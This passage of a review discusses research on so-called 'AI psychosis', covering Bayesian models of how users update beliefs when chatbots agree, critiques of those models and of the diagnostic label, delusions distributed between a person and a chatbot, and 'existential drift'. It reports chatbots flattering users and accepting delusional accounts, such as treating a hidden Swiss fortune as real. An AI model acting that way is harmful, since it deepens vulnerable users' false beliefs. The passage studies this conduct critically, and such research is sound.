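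Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) reply in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that the critics misunderstand how researchers use Bayesian models and that they do not test the models against specific alternatives. (Thomas Griffiths later studied sycophantic chatbots with Batista.) Bowers and Davis answer that it is not always clear what these models explain, beyond the fact that people perform nearly as well as possible.

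The objection barely weakens Chandra and colleagues' main result, because they showed what follows from stated rules and did not fit their model to anyone's behavior. The objection is a more serious problem for theories of delusion that allow priors to be too weak at one stage or level and too strong at another.

Researchers can test the claim that real users update their beliefs roughly as Bayesians do, but they have to measure the inputs first. Suppose a user says she is 20 percent sure of an idea, and thinks the chatbot endorses 90 percent of true ideas and 30 percent of false ones. An endorsement should then make her 43 percent sure. If users with similar answers usually ended up at 60 percent, or didn't change their minds at all, the model would be wrong about them. It would also be wrong if people who had seen a chatbot endorse both an idea and its opposite still became more confident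 whenever it agreed with them.

Researchers could meet Griffiths and colleagues' demand for an alternative to the Bayesian model with a simple rule, in which a user's confidence rises three percentage points each time the chatbot agrees and falls three points each time it objects. Both this rule and Bayes' rule predict that confidence rises with repeated agreement, so observing that rise would not distinguish them. But only the Bayesian model predicts that warning users about flattery will reduce the effect of agreement and make a later objection more credible.

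Two existing studies tested their hypotheses in ways that could have counted against them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* found evidence that influence runs in both directions between chatbot and user, but it did not specifically test Bayesian updating. Batista and Griffiths registered their predictions before collecting data, and the results supported their predictions about confidence but not all of their predictions about discovery.

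### What "AI psychosis" covers

Nielsen and Osler also object to the name "AI psychosis" because it groups together conditions that may have little in common. Au Yeung and colleagues (2025), for example, define it as any adverse psychological symptoms that begin or worsen after intense or prolonged use of AI. An anxious person whose insomnia got worse after heavy AI use would meet this definition without being psychotic.

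Classifying cases by what the delusion is about does not solve the problem. People with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all believe that their neighbors are spying on them, but may need different treatment. Nielsen and Osler think the label "AI-induced psychosis" is no better, and compare it to a diagnosis of "job loss psychosis". But they accept that a dramatic name may help pressure companies to make their products safer.

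One hypothesis is that many of the reported cases may be what French psychiatrists called *bouffée délirante*, a psychosis that begins suddenly and clears up within weeks or even days. This is unconfirmed, since nobody knows the correct diagnosis for most of the people in the news reports.

The criticism is compatible with the models of sycophancy, but if many of these cases are naturally short, recovery soon after a chatbot stops agreeing is weaker evidence for the models. The change in the chatbot may be the reason someone recovers, but a brief psychosis might have ended at about the same time anyway.

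### Delusions shared with a machine

Osler questions the assumption that a delusion exists only in the user's mind. She starts from a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, records addresses in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his memory. Osler argues that a delusion can similarly be distributed between a person and a chatbot if the person regularly uses the chatbot to remember, plan and interpret events.

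Unlike a notebook, a chatbot also seems like another person, and people rely on one another to confirm what is real. When Osler hears ringing, she asks her partner whether he hears it too, in case it is her tinnitus. A chatbot offers similar confirmation, but it often starts by accepting the user's account. If Osler asks Claude how to recover a fortune that her mother has hidden in a Swiss vault, it treats the story as true and suggests hiring a lawyer. A chatbot usually cannot check private details of a user's life, so better fact-checking would not solve this problem.

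This mostly adds to the models by explaining why a chatbot's agreement can feel like confirmation from another person. Osler accepts that much of her argument would hold even if delusions were not literally distributed. If they are distributed, losing the chat history should damage the delusion, just as losing the notebook would damage Otto's memory. The user might remember fewer details and find the delusion harder to develop. In Chandra and colleagues' model, however, deleting the history would leave the user's belief unchanged.

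### A conversation with nobody there

*Speaking to No One* (Brosnahan and Lipińska, 2026) focuses on what it calls ontological dissonance, the conflict between a chatbot's attentive language and the absence of anyone behind it. Most users deal with this conflict by treating the chatbot as a tool. But for someone who has become attached, leaving can feel like losing a relationship, while staying means setting aside the knowledge that nobody is there. Brosnahan and Lipińska compare this to a double bind, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's term for conflicting demands that a person can neither satisfy nor escape.

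They use this to explain why disclaimers often fail. In one example, a chatbot says that it does not understand things as people do and that it follows guidelines. The user concludes that the chatbot is being restricted, as if it had a hidden mind that was not allowed to speak freely.

Bayes' rule can explain the same failure. Suppose the user thinks that a conscious chatbot under restrictions would deny being conscious 95 percent of the time, and that an unconscious one would do so 99 percent of the time. A denial then multiplies the user's odds that the chatbot is conscious by about 0.96, which hardly changes them.

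The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the user is responding to evidence, better evidence from an independent source should help. Brosnahan and Lipińska expect that information alone won't be enough, and recommend rebuilding contact with other people. They also want chatbots to stop using language that implies abilities chatbots don't have. Researchers could test the effect of such language by removing phrases such as "I understand" from a chatbot's replies while keeping the factual claims the same.

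Brosnahan and Lipińska present their account as a complement to theories of mutual amplification. It fits Brooks's case less well, because his recovery after consulting Gemini looks more like a response to evidence. It fits better with many of the users in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, who believed that their chatbot was sentient or that they had made it so. For them, the apparent presence of a speaker was part of the delusion.

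Nielsen and Osler go further and describe what they call existential drift, a gradual change in what seems real and ordinary to a person. The person may notice the growing distance from other people, or may miss it because the chatbot feels like company. Similar changes can happen in cults, although a cult is still a community of real people. Nielsen and Osler do not regard drift as psychosis in itself, and they call their account of how it happens speculative.

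Existential drift is the hardest of these ideas to fit into the models, because it changes the background against which a person forms beliefs. A modeler could represent it as a change in many priors at once, but would have to specify the changes in advance to avoid Bowers and Davis's objection. Researchers could look for drift by repeatedly asking chatbot users how much they feel they share a world with other people and how strongly they hold particular unusual ideas. If Nielsen and Osler are right, the feeling of a shared world should often begin to weaken before the person becomes firmly convinced of any one idea.
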